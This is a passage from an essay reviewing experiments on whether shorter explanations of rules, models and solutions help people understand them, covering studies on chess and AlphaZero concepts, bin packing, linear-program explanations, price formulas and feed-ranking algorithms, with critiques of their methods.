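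To count as good, a description had to mention every building block in the right order, or say correctly how some of them made the move work. Only 3 of the online workers' 70 descriptions of wins in two were good, although about 45% of the moves with poor descriptions were correct. None of the 86 descriptions of wins in three was good, in either trial. These people could often do what they couldn't explain, like the native speakers who use "she is running" correctly without knowing the rule. The rates probably understate what people knew, because the experimenters preferred to ask about moves that had been wrong or slow.

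One remedy for a rule that is too long is to teach it in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with people who had no background in programming. The participants learned to put fruit in order of weight using a balance scale. Those who learned to merge two sorted rows into one before learning to sort did better than those who learned the same things in the opposite order. A count of clauses can't predict this difference, because both orders contain the same clauses. Some participants rediscovered methods computer scientists use that split a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. Participants who also saw machine-learned explanations adapted their strategies more successfully.

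### Leaving out irrelevant detail

In the Island Game, the short and long rules were for different tasks. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, February 2026) kept the task fixed and changed only the explanation.

Their participants learned to classify invented flowers, mushrooms and cacti. A flower might have a scent, for example, if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. Flowers that live in water or mud need water, while those that live in sand don't. Saribatur and colleagues simplified the explanations in two ways:

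- removal: if every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation leaves the spikes out, because they never decide anything
- clustering: if water and mud always lead to the same answer, the explanation says "water or mud" in place of the particular habitat

A formal condition ensures that the simplified rules still give the right answer for every plant in the set. It doesn't cover plants outside the set. If a flower with smooth leaves were added, the explanation that leaves out spikes could be wrong.

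For each kind of plant, participants saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations. Of the 97 participants (the paper reports 99, but its groups add up to 97), 19 saw full explanations, 19 saw clustering, 15 saw removal and 44 saw both.

Clustering made people more accurate than the full explanations did (p = 0.009), and so did clustering with removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The group with both answered faster than the groups with full explanations or clustering only. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that clustering improves understanding while removal saves effort. The claim about effort is plausible, but it rests on the combined group. They report no significant time saving for removal alone, though with 15 people in the removal-only group, they could easily have missed one.

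People made fewer mistakes with clustered explanations, even though clustering can make an explanation longer, since "water or mud" has more words than "water". Removal makes an explanation shorter, but the people who saw the shortened explanations were not significantly more accurate. The benefit of clustering therefore didn't come from having less to read. A clustered explanation gives people information about a habitat that the example in front of them doesn't have, which is useful when a flower from that habitat comes up in the test.

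Participants' confidence and their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey would not have revealed the difference in their test results.

### Learning chess from rules and from examples

The winning rule for the Island Game closely resembles the fork in chess, in which one piece attacks two others at once and the opponent can save only one. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* uses the fork to show what a readable chess strategy would look like. The logical rule is roughly that a move is a fork if the piece that moves then attacks enemy pieces on two different squares. This rule comes from chess books, not from the program.

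The program learned its rules from 1,297 moves by beginners in online games, and the researchers tested them on 100 more. They measured how often a rule applied, how often it chose the beginner's move, and how much worse or better its moves were according to a chess engine. By the engine's measure, the rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a low standard, and good imitation of a beginner wouldn't teach anyone to play well. The researchers leave tests with people for later and propose to judge readability in the meantime by measures such as the size of the rules. The Island Game is a reason for caution about using size, because its smallest rule was the one that had nothing in it to learn.

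In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, and gave them no written rules.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into thousands of numbers on the way to choosing a move. To find something to teach, Schut and colleagues looked for weighted sums of these numbers that were higher at every step of the line AlphaZero preferred than in the worse lines it had considered. They required most of the weights to be zero, and they call each set of weights a concept. To find out which concepts were worth teaching, they used example positions to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on each concept it didn't already know. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because these did not seem specific to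 AlphaZero's games rather than human ones.

Each grandmaster then solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the play that would follow, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen.

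All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from none out of 12 to five, and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The grandmasters seem to have learned something without being given an explanation in words. It is less clear whether this is understanding without explanation, because AlphaZero's continuations partly explain a move by showing what happens after it and why the alternatives fail. An expert can turn these continuations into reasons. One grandmaster wrote that a queen move stopped a knight and protected a pawn, and that the queen would be better placed if White later advanced another pawn. But these reasons concern only one position. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the positions for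 a single concept have in common, and they describe the concept only tentatively. So the grandmasters may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet state.

It is also uncertain whether the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that the puzzles differ in difficulty and that the lesson may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. They argue that world champions do this anyway, which is reasonable but hard to check. A comparison group would have helped. When Schut and colleagues trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, lessons on a concept worked better than lessons on randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for people, so the study can't measure an explanatory effect in the sense of Ai and colleagues.

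If the grandmasters did understand the concepts, they did so without a short statement of any of them. Each concept could be called short in the network's terms, because most of its weights are zero, but the grandmasters never saw the weights and could not have used them.

### Short rules that are hard to use

The best evidence for short explanations comes from a 2025 trial in which Muggleton and colleagues taught people to find faults in electrical circuits. Each circuit had one broken part, and participants had to choose the test that would narrow down its location fastest. Forty people learned from practice alone, 42 also read short explanations by an expert, and 62 read longer ones that language models had written from machine-learned rules. For the last step, the expert essentially advised picking the test that splits the suspect parts most evenly.

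Overall, neither kind of explanation helped significantly. Among the 56 people who had started well, those with the expert's text did about one standard deviation better on circuits than those with no explanation, but those with the longer text did not do better than those with no explanation. The researchers looked at this subgroup only after the main analysis had found nothing, so the result needs repeating. The texts also differed in more than length, since an expert may know better what to leave out.

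The language models that graded the texts preferred the long ones. They also gave higher marks to new, longer explanations of the Island Game than to the ones that had taught people to win it. The graders rewarded depth and detail, and their instructions did not make them penalise an explanation that took more effort than the task itself.

So some evidence supports a limit on length, at least for people with little time to study. Below the limit, length is a poor guide, because two rules of similar length can take very different amounts of work to apply. An earlier program, MIGO, learned noughts and crosses without the idea of a pair. Its rule for winning in two is to make a move after which your opponent can't win at once and can't stop you winning next turn. In English this is hardly longer than MIPlain's rule, and it picks out the same kind of winning move. But to check a move that leaves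 four squares empty, you have to go through four replies and up to three moves of your own after each, whereas with MIPlain's rule you only have to count the pairs on the board.

The difference comes from the word "pair", which the experimenters had to define and teach before the rule could be short. As with Shapiro's chess concepts, a good term saved work every time someone used the rule. However, Ai and colleagues didn't teach anyone MIGO's version. Their evidence that low mental effort matters comes from three rules for three different kinds of position. Teaching each version of the win-in-two rule to a separate group would be a better test.

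## Two equally good solutions, one easier to understand

The Island Game's rules applied to different kinds of position, which made them hard to compare. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) instead asked people which of two equally good solutions to the same puzzle was easier to understand.

### A packing problem with two best answers

The puzzle is to pack items into bins. Each item has a size and each bin has a capacity, and the aim is to make the total size of the packed items as large as possible. Some items may have to be left out. Hospitals solve a similar problem when they divide patients, who need different amounts of care, among nurses with limited time.

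Suppose there are two bins, which hold 10 and 7, and four items of sizes 7, 5, 3 and 2. The items add up to 17, and so do the bins, so a packing that uses every item can't be beaten. There are exactly two:

| | Bin of 10 | Bin of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First packing | 7 and 3 | 5 and 2 |
| Second packing | 5, 3 and 2 | 7 |

A greedy packer produces the first packing. She starts with the largest bin and keeps adding the largest item that fits, then moves on to the next bin, much like someone loading a car with the big suitcases first. The 7 goes into the bin of 10 and leaves 3 places. The 5 is too big for them, but the 3 fits. The 5 and the 2 then fill the other bin.

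A person can describe the second packing in a few words by saying that the 7 goes into the bin of 7 and everything else goes into the other. This packing is simpler in the sense that it is shorter to state, although the first is easier to build by a familiar method.

### Three measures of complexity

Pegler and colleagues gave each solution three scores. The first is its distance from the greedy packing, which is the number of item-to-bin assignments one must remove or add to turn one packing into the other. The first packing has a distance of 0. To get the second packing from it, one moves the 7 out of the bin of 10, and the 5 and the 2 out of the bin of 7. Each move removes one assignment and adds another, so the second packing's distance is 6.

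The second score measures how complex the contents of a packing's bins are, on average. Pegler and colleagues wanted a bin to count as simple if it holds few items and is nearly full or nearly empty, so they wrote a probability model meant to make such bins likely. They defined a bin's complexity as the negative logarithm of its probability, the same formula that gave the length of the rain reports earlier.

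This score doesn't quite do what they wanted. In the model, each extra item adds the same amount to a bin's complexity, so moving an item from one bin to another leaves the average for this part of the score unchanged. The single-item bin therefore gives the second packing no advantage. All the bins in the example are full, so the only remaining difference is the balance of item sizes within a bin, and its effect depends on the model's settings. Pegler and colleagues fitted these settings separately for each of two studies. With the first settings, even splits count as simple, and the second packing comes out simpler by about 0.05. With the later settings, which hardly distinguish even from uneven splits, the first packing comes out simpler by about 0.001.

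The third score is the disorder of the display. Participants saw a grid that had a row for each item, a column for each bin, and a dot marking each item's bin. Disorder ranges from 0, when the rows and the columns are each sorted by size in either direction, to 1. In the example, listing the items as 7, 5, 3, 2 gives 0, while listing them as 5, 7, 2, 3 puts two of the six pairs of items out of order and gives 0.44. Reordering the rows or columns can change this score, but it doesn't change the packing.

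### What people preferred

Pegler and colleagues refined their measures in an exploratory study with 73 people. They then registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and repeated the study with new participants recruited online. Of the 87 people who finished with usable data, 73 remained after exclusions. Each participant first solved seven packing problems and got feedback, then compared 25 pairs of solutions to problems with four to six bins and seven to nine items. For each pair, they chose "definitely" or "slightly" left or right, with no time limit. The analysis covers 1,668 judgements.

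One exclusion rule may have removed participants who understood the solutions well. Two of the 25 pairs were attention checks that showed the same solution twice, and participants had a button for reporting duplicates. The rule excluded anyone who pressed it on two or more of the other pairs, which accounts for 13 of the 14 exclusions. But two of those other pairs also showed the same packing twice, with the items or bins reordered in one display. The rule would have excluded a participant who correctly reported both as duplicates.

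People preferred the simpler solution on all three measures. The table shows the effect of making one solution more complex by one standard deviation, a typical difference between paired solutions.

| Measure | Cut in the odds of choosing the more complex solution, exploratory study | The same, preregistered study | Fall in probability, preregistered study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the greedy packing | 33% | 27% | 7.6 points |
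| Complexity within bins | 14% | 21% | 5.7 points |
| Disorder of the display | 41% | 31% | 8.8 points |

The effect is smaller than the cut in odds may suggest. People chose the right-hand solution about 45% of the time when the two solutions had equal scores, and about 37% of the time when the right-hand solution was one standard deviation further from the greedy packing.

In a sorted grid, the dots of a greedy packing run roughly along the diagonal, so people might simply have liked diagonals. Pegler and colleagues therefore controlled for each display's distance from a diagonal. This distance affected choices in the exploratory study but had no reliable effect in the preregistered one. Distance from the greedy packing had a reliable effect even in the preregistered study. This is fairly good evidence that people responded to how the items were packed as well as to the picture.

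Pegler and colleagues expected people to decide faster when two solutions differed more. In the preregistered study, this happened only for distance from the greedy packing, where each standard deviation of difference cut decision time by about 4%. In the exploratory study, larger differences on all three measures had gone with faster decisions. They also expected people to look longer at the more complex solution, but webcam eye tracking showed no such effect in either study. Webcams track eyes too crudely to rule out a small effect.

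### How much the measures explain

The three measures and the diagonal control together explain about 8% of the variance in people's choices. Pegler and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 87.7% and infer that much of the remaining variance could have systematic causes that they did not measure. The ceiling is the share of participants (64 of 73) whose answers were consistent across the three pairs made from three solutions to one problem. For example, someone who found A easier than B and B easier than C was consistent if she also found A easier than C.

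The comparison isn't sound, because one figure is a share of variance and the other is a share of people, and the second would be high even if people guessed. Three pairs allow eight patterns of answers, of which only two are circular, so someone guessing at random would have a 75% chance of being consistent. If everybody either had a firm ranking or guessed, the nine inconsistent people would imply about 36 guessers, half the sample. In the exploratory study, 58 of 71 people were consistent, which guessing alone could easily produce.

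Even a true measure of consistency would not give the ceiling on what features that are supposed to affect everyone alike can explain, because two people can each be consistent and prefer opposite things. People's preferences do seem to have differed in this way, since the explained variance rises from 8% to 20% when the analysis allows for differences between people. The estimated spread implies that about one person in four leaned towards packings with a higher score for complexity within bins, and about one in seven towards packings further from the greedy one. A better way to find the ceiling would be to show people the same pair twice, some time apart, and see how often they give the same answer.

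### Seeming easy and being understood

The study asked participants which solution was easier to understand, but did not test whether they understood either one. Half of the judgements took under eight seconds, which is little time to work through two packings of at least seven items. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have chosen the tidier picture or the packing they would have made themselves. Such impressions are weak evidence, as the ratings in Saribatur and colleagues' plant experiment showed.

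Pegler and colleagues suggest better tests for future studies. People could complete a half-finished packing, find an error in one, or adapt one when the requirements change. A head nurse has to adapt a plan in much the same way when one patient suddenly needs more care, and the plan she adapts best might not be the one she first found easier to understand.

A greedy packing helps people understand how somebody could have built the solution, but not why no other solution is better. Suppose the items in the example are 7, 6 and 4. The greedy packer puts the 7 into the bin of 10 and the 6 into the bin of 7, and has no room for the 4, so she packs 13. The best packing puts the 6 and the 4 into the bin of 10 and the 7 into the bin of 7, for a total of 17. It is five changes away from the greedy packing, yet anyone can see why it is best, because every item is packed and both bins are full.

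Someone who starts by looking for exact fits would find this packing immediately. They would also find the second packing in the original example, which scores worse than the first on distance from the greedy method. Pegler and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distance from only one strategy and don't know whether other strategies that come naturally to people would give the same results.

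### Choosing among the best solutions

Small packing problems often have more than one best packing. Pegler and colleagues generated 20,000 random problems, and 13,269 passed all their checks, which included having at least two different best packings. A solver normally returns the first one it finds. To get the others, the researchers kept rerunning the solver with a constraint that ruled out every solution already found, collecting up to 100 for each problem. A planning program could do the same and then show its user the packing with the lowest complexity.

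It could also subtract a small penalty for complexity while it searches:

score = total size packed − λ × distance from the greedy packing

If λ is 0.1, the first packing in the example scores 17 and the second scores 17 − 0.6 = 16.4, so the solver returns the first. All the item sizes in the study were multiples of 5, so the solver will never choose a simpler packing over a better one as long as the whole penalty stays below 5. With a larger λ it sometimes will, and the user then trades quality for simplicity, as Zhang's shop would if it used a one-sentence policy. Pegler and colleagues leave to later work how much quality people would give up.

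Sorting the display takes even less effort. It doesn't lower the quality of the solution, works even when there is only one best solution, and reduces the measure with the largest estimated effect. Since people differ, a program could also learn how much weight each user puts on the three measures. It would be wise, though, to find out what people are responding to in the measure of complexity within bins before relying on it.

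### How people explain such solutions themselves

When a problem has only one best solution and people find that solution hard to follow, somebody has to explain it as it is. Frank Jäkel, one of the researchers behind the packing study, had worked on how to do this with Inga Ibs, Claire Ott and Constantin Rothkopf at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They began by asking how people explain their own solutions.

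Their main task was a game called the Furniture Factory. Players can build four kinds of furniture from fixed stocks of materials, and they try to make as much profit as possible. This is a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Each chair, for instance, adds a fixed profit and uses a fixed amount of wood. Companies and governments use linear programs with millions of variables to plan things like energy supply, and often even experts can't say why a plan came out as it did.

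In one study described in *PlexPlain* (Hülsmann, Ibs and colleagues, 2023), players explained each action as they took it. In another, 31 players could not undo their moves and explained their strategies afterwards. Many simplified the problem by attending mainly to profit or mainly to the limits. Their explanations also went step by step and avoided circular dependencies. In a linear program, the best number of tables and the best number of chairs can depend on each other, because both products need wood. Players avoided this by making the decisions in order, for example by settling the number of tables first and then using the remaining wood for chairs. A greedy packing also has such an order, which may be part of why people find it easier.

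The researchers turned the explanations into general building blocks, such as "choose whatever uses the least wood". They then recorded the moves of another 167 players, and on average the building blocks fitted 87% of a player's decisions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision counts if at least one building block fits it, and with only four kinds of furniture to choose from, a varied set will fit many random moves too.

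The players often did well but had trouble finding or recognising the best solution, according to *Explaining Decisions* (Ott, 2025). A player could thus have a sensible reason for every step and still not know whether a better plan existed. An explanation of the best plan therefore has to show that no better one exists.

Ott and Jäkel's program *SimplifEx* tries to do so for linear programs. It first simplifies the problem and looks for cases of dominance, where one option is better than another and should come first. It then explains the rest of the solution step by step, using heuristics like those of the players. Hülsmann and colleagues report a test on the classic problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs, with a limit of four units of each food. The explanation first sets the foods with very good nutritional values to the limit, then fills the gaps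 with other foods. In a small energy example, coal is cheaper than gas but emits more carbon dioxide, and the plan must stay within a carbon budget. The explanation starts with gas, but if the gas plant's emissions are lower, the budget is easier to meet and the explanation starts with coal.

In *Cognitive Strategies and Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Ibs (2026) describes another method, which builds explanations from a grammar of terms that the players had used. Hülsmann and colleagues describe an early version that searches for the shortest combination of building blocks that best describes a solution. This method follows the conciseness proposal but fixes the language in advance, taking it from the way people talk about the task, much as Shapiro took his concepts from a chess master.

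In both methods, the explanation presents the steps in an order that the solver didn't follow. The solver didn't select gas before evaluating coal, so the explanation would be an unfaithful account of how the solver worked. It can still correctly explain why the plan is good, which probably matters more to a planner who wants to defend the plan to a city council.

A different approach is to compare the plan with an alternative the user has in mind. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) develops such explanations and tests them partly on data from a bachelor's degree with 82 units, 16 of them core units. A student might ask why her plan puts a course in the third year instead of the second, and a good answer would name the requirement that moving it would break. She would learn nothing about the plan as a whole, but she may not need to.

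All of these explanations get harder to give as problems grow. Hülsmann and colleagues found that explanations became very complex when decisions depended on one another over time, as they do in energy systems, and they left this as an open problem. If a battery charges at noon for use in the evening, an explanation can't simply start with either hour.

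## When a shorter model is easier to predict

The packing study asked people which solution looked easier to understand, but not what they could do with it. Other researchers have given people rules and models of different lengths and scored the people on simulation tests and similar tasks. People usually scored higher with shorter models. But in a 2026 experiment, people could hardly predict some very short rules and had little trouble predicting a ranking by a large language model.

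### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules by hand in the style of a machine-learned model. Each set described what one alien liked to eat in various circumstances. For example, a rule might be that when the alien is grumpy on a rainy day, it wants dairy or vegetables. A second version of the experiment replaced circumstances and food with symptoms and drugs. Participants had to rely on the rules because nobody has background knowledge about aliens, and every question concerned a different alien.

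Participants had the rules in front of them and answered three kinds of question:

- simulation: given some facts about the alien, choose a meal it will like
- verification: given the facts and a meal, decide whether the alien will like it
- "what if": decide whether the answer changes when one of the facts changes

The rule sets had between 2 and 10 lines. Some contained new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that appeared twice in the rules. Half of these rule sets had an extra line for each combination, giving it a name that the rules then used. In the other half, the full combination appeared each time.

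Lage and colleagues recruited 900 online workers and analysed the answers of 367. The table gives the range across the two versions of the experiment. People rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

| Change to the rules | Extra time for a correct answer | Change in rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds | +0.05 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds | +0.12 |
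| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds | +0.18 to +0.25 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 to 13 seconds | +0.12 to +0.23 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) | +0.06 to +0.07 (not significant) |

New concepts had a significant effect on time in both versions, while the two measures of length had a significant effect in only one. A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. People generally took longest and made the most mistakes on "what if" questions.

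None of the changes in the table had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that length doesn't matter for accuracy, because the researchers told people to put accuracy before speed, so those who found a rule set hard could slow down instead of making mistakes. The researchers also dropped more than half of the people they had recruited, nearly all for failing the practice questions, so the analysis mostly left out people who struggle with rules of any length.

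Lage and colleagues expected names to save time, but people took longer with the named versions. These had three more lines on average, which should add only about three seconds, and the delay was eight seconds or more. Terms such as "pair" did make rules easier to use in the chess and Island Game cases, but a player uses that word on every move, while each alien's concepts applied to only one question. A name also saves no words if the rules use it only twice. Writing out "calm or nodding" twice takes six words, and so does defining a one-word name for it and then using the name twice. The choice of names may have been unhelpful too. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by much of the same team, used "windy" to mean that an alien was checking the news or coughing.

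People mostly gave higher difficulty ratings when they took longer. This may mean that ratings can replace slower tests, but these workers earned more per hour when they finished sooner, so they had a reason to dislike anything slow.

### A price formula with two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave people a real model to work with. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. One version of the model had two inputs:

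price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $840,000, which participants saw rounded to $800,000. The other version had six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and was about equally accurate. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its outputs. Another group had no model.

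Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which both versions of the model gave the same rounded price, so any difference between the groups with a model came from what they knew about it, not from the quality of its advice.

After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would output for twelve new ones. They then saw the output and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for.

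People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's output most accurately (p < 0.001). Those who saw the eight-input formula were the least accurate, behind even people who saw no formula. An eight-part sum is too much for most people to do in their heads, and trying may work less well than remembering the prices given for similar apartments. So showing people how a model works helped them predict it only when the model was short. The researchers had planned the test of the two-input formula in advance, but noticed the poor result for the eight-input formula afterwards. They found the same poor result with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country.

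People who could predict the model better did not use it better. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price, but nearly everyone adjusted it. Those who saw the two-input formula strayed from the model about as far as those who had the eight-input version and saw no formula. The first group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no visible effect on their estimates and did not recur in the second experiment. In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, there was also no significant difference between these two groups in how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the model's.

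### Three bathrooms and one bedroom

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment has. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this to test whether people would notice a large mistake. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-input formula prices at about $1.5 million. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The second experiment gave the same result.

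In a milder case, the two-input formula overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms by $541,000, but seeing a formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's price. People without a model came closer to the true price than people with one.

The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. Their third experiment fits this idea. Participants priced every apartment themselves before they heard of the model, which made them look at the apartments properly, and the visible formula then did no harm. But these participants also had their own first estimate in front of them when they gave their final one. Participants in the earlier experiments instead saw their guess of the model's output. Those who knew the formula had guessed high, which could have raised their own estimates.

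In the fourth experiment, 800 people skipped the guessing step and used the two-input model. Seeing the formula still made people worse at correcting mistakes, so the guesses can't be the whole cause. Some participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and those among them who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't.

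This supports the idea of distraction but doesn't prove it, because the warning both drew people's attention to the odd layout and told them to take it into account when estimating. People who see that each bathroom adds $350,000 may notice the three bathrooms but take the formula as a good reason for the high price. Telling them to consider the layout could correct that mistake too.

The visible formula helped the researchers themselves design the trap, because they could see from it that extra bathrooms would push the price too high. They had time to study the formula and were looking for its weaknesses, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of a dollar or two. People can use a short model's formula to find its mistakes, but they may not look unless somebody gives them a reason to.

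### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

In these experiments a short model helped people who could read it. Users of social media normally can't read the algorithm that ranks their posts and have to work it out from what they see. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, claim that people can do this whenever an algorithm meets three conditions, however complicated its code:

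- available: the idea behind the ranking comes to mind easily in that setting
- compact: the person can treat it as a single idea, even if it has several parts
- aligned: the algorithm applies the idea as the person would

They also claim that if even one condition fails, people won't be able to predict the algorithm accurately.

To test this, they built 25 ranking algorithms and assigned each to about 50 of 1,250 online participants. Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X for at least a minute, without being told their algorithm's rule. The top of the feed came from the eighth of posts that the algorithm ranked highest, and the bottom from the eighth it ranked lowest. They then saw pairs of new posts, one from each of these groups, and said which the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on the first 10 pairs and were tested on the next 30, where guessing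 would score 50%.

The table shows one or two algorithms for each combination of conditions.

| Algorithm ranks first the posts with | Available | Compact | Aligned | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most likes | yes | yes | yes | about 80% or more |
| The best writing, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes | about 80% or more |
| The highest share of commas in their punctuation | no | yes | yes | 60% or less |
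| The highest value of likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | yes | no | yes | 60% or less |
| The most likes, after random swaps between posts | yes | yes | no | just over 60% |
| The highest sum of three grammatical measures, such as word length | no | no | yes | 60% or less |
| The most to do with winter, as rated by GPT-4o from an unclear prompt | no | yes | no | 60% or less |
| The highest combined rating for four conservative values | yes | no | no | 60% or less |
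| The same grammatical sum, with random noise | no | no | no | 60% or less |

Five algorithms met all three conditions. One of them put the newest posts first, another the most toxic, and a third those that read most like factual reports. On average, people predicted the five correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the other 20. The lowest accuracy for any of the five was 79.6%, which was still higher than the best result among the other 20, 61.6%.

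### Whether the three conditions are necessary and sufficient

If the researchers' labels had nothing to do with how predictable an algorithm is, the chance that those five algorithms would take the top five places out of 25 would be 1 in 53,130. The labels are clearly related to predictability, but it is less clear that the conditions are necessary and sufficient, as Popowski and colleagues claim.

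Their claim that the conditions are sufficient is nearly true by definition. If a person thinks of the right idea, can hold it in mind, and applies it just as the algorithm does, she will predict the algorithm correctly, and no experiment could show otherwise. The experiment instead tests whether researchers can tell in advance which algorithms will meet the conditions for most people. They seem good at this when the cases are clear. But they labelled the algorithms by their own judgement, and many of those that failed were deliberately odd, like the one that subtracts 20 times the number of retweets.

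An earlier version of the study included an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views. Popowski and colleagues had labelled it as not compact, yet people predicted it significantly better than chance. The participants' descriptions showed that many had used some other idea that happened to give the same answers. In a follow-up, people did worse on posts chosen to rule out such coincidences. The researchers then left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because a rule with two inputs was a borderline case. They report all this openly, and their explanation is plausible. Still, leaving out the hardest cases makes a theory look better, and real feeds probably contain many borderline cases.

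The conditions are necessary only for people who have to discover the rule themselves. "Posts with a high share of commas come first" is a simple rule, and anyone who heard it could count the commas. Participants who completely worked out their algorithm's rule then scored 97.5% on average. The difficulty was therefore in thinking of commas, and one sentence from the designer would remove it. Popowski and colleagues agree that designers can make an idea available by telling people about it. But no group in their experiment was told the rule, so it can't show how much this would help with the algorithms that aren't compact.

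The experiment also doesn't show that meeting only some of the conditions is useless. The analysis found no significant effect for any condition by itself, but its estimates are rough. For alignment alone, the best estimate is a rise from about 48% to 58% correct, and the true effect could be zero or twice as large. People may also tolerate a fair amount of misalignment, as the researchers suggest. Every pair matched a post from the top eighth with one from the bottom eighth, so people never had to compare two posts that the algorithm ranked close together. They would surely score below 85% on such pairs, where small differences between their idea of good writing and GPT-4o's would matter more.

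### Simple to compute and simple to grasp

Popowski and colleagues distinguish computational simplicity, which is how simple an algorithm is for a computer to run, from cognitive simplicity, which is how simple it is for a person to grasp. Their results show that an algorithm can have one without the other. People could barely predict the comma rule, which a programmer can write in a line or two, but they predicted the ranking by writing quality about 80% of the time or better, even though it needs a language model with a vast number of weights.

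The conciseness proposal can partly accommodate this. The researchers gave GPT-4o a prompt of a few sentences that described good writing and asked for a score from 0 to 1. That prompt is a short description of the ranking for any reader who already has a sense of what good writing is, as people and language models do. Only a reader starting from nothing would need the weights. In an appendix, Popowski and colleagues suggest using minimum description length to measure how compact an algorithm is. That could work if the algorithm were described in terms of ideas the audience already has, but somebody would first have to find out what those ideas are.

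A short description is easy to follow once people have it, but its length doesn't help them discover it, though. No measure of length can explain why the comma rule is hard to discover, because the rule is short in both code and English. People know what a comma is, but they don't expect a social media feed to depend on one. When the feed did not depend on likes, views or other signs of engagement, 44% of participants still thought it did.

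The older experiments support the same distinction in cases where people could read the rules. The two price formulas, a sum of three terms and a sum of nine, are about equally trivial for a computer, but people guessing prices did worse with the nine-term formula than with no formula. In the alien experiment, naming the concepts slowed people down more than the extra lines alone would suggest. Lage and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan. In both experiments, the length of the text only roughly indicated how much work the reader had to do.

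### Right predictions from wrong ideas

At the end of the feed experiment, participants described how they thought their algorithm worked. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched the real rule completely or closely, and 125 of them were among the roughly 250 people assigned one of the five predictable algorithms. So about half of the people with a predictable algorithm had a partly or wholly wrong idea of it, yet most of them must have predicted it well for the average to reach 85%.

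They could do so because different ideas often led to the same answers. In the pairs participants saw for the likes algorithm, the post with more likes always had more retweets, replies and views too. Someone who thought the feed ranked posts by retweets would have got every pair right. Choosing the less toxic post would have matched the writing-quality algorithm in 85% of pairs. One woman's algorithm subtracted retweets from likes and divided the result by views. She chose the post with fewer words and was right 87% of the time.

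This weakens the evidence for the theory a little, since people may have predicted the writing-quality algorithm without thinking about writing. It is a bigger problem for the simulation test as a measure of understanding. The person who thinks retweets determine the output gets the same score as someone who knows the rule, but she will be wrong about posts with many likes and few retweets. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to include such posts, just as a tester would have to ask the broker about more than middle names.

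Even a well-designed simulation test measures only one of the abilities that make up understanding. In the apartment experiments, the people who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model, but they belonged to the group that was worse at assessing its outputs when it made a large mistake. An experimenter who tested only prediction would have recommended showing everyone the short formula, even though a test of mistakes might have supported hiding it.

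Popowski and colleagues accept that noticing errors and explaining outputs may require knowledge of how an algorithm works inside, which their conditions don't cover. In their example, one user of a feed wants entertainment and needs to know only that popular posts come first and inappropriate ones last. Another user of the same feed writes about her past self-harm to reach people who are recovering from it. She needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate, and she could score 100% on pairs of very different posts without finding out.

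## A network that predicts orbits without the law of gravity

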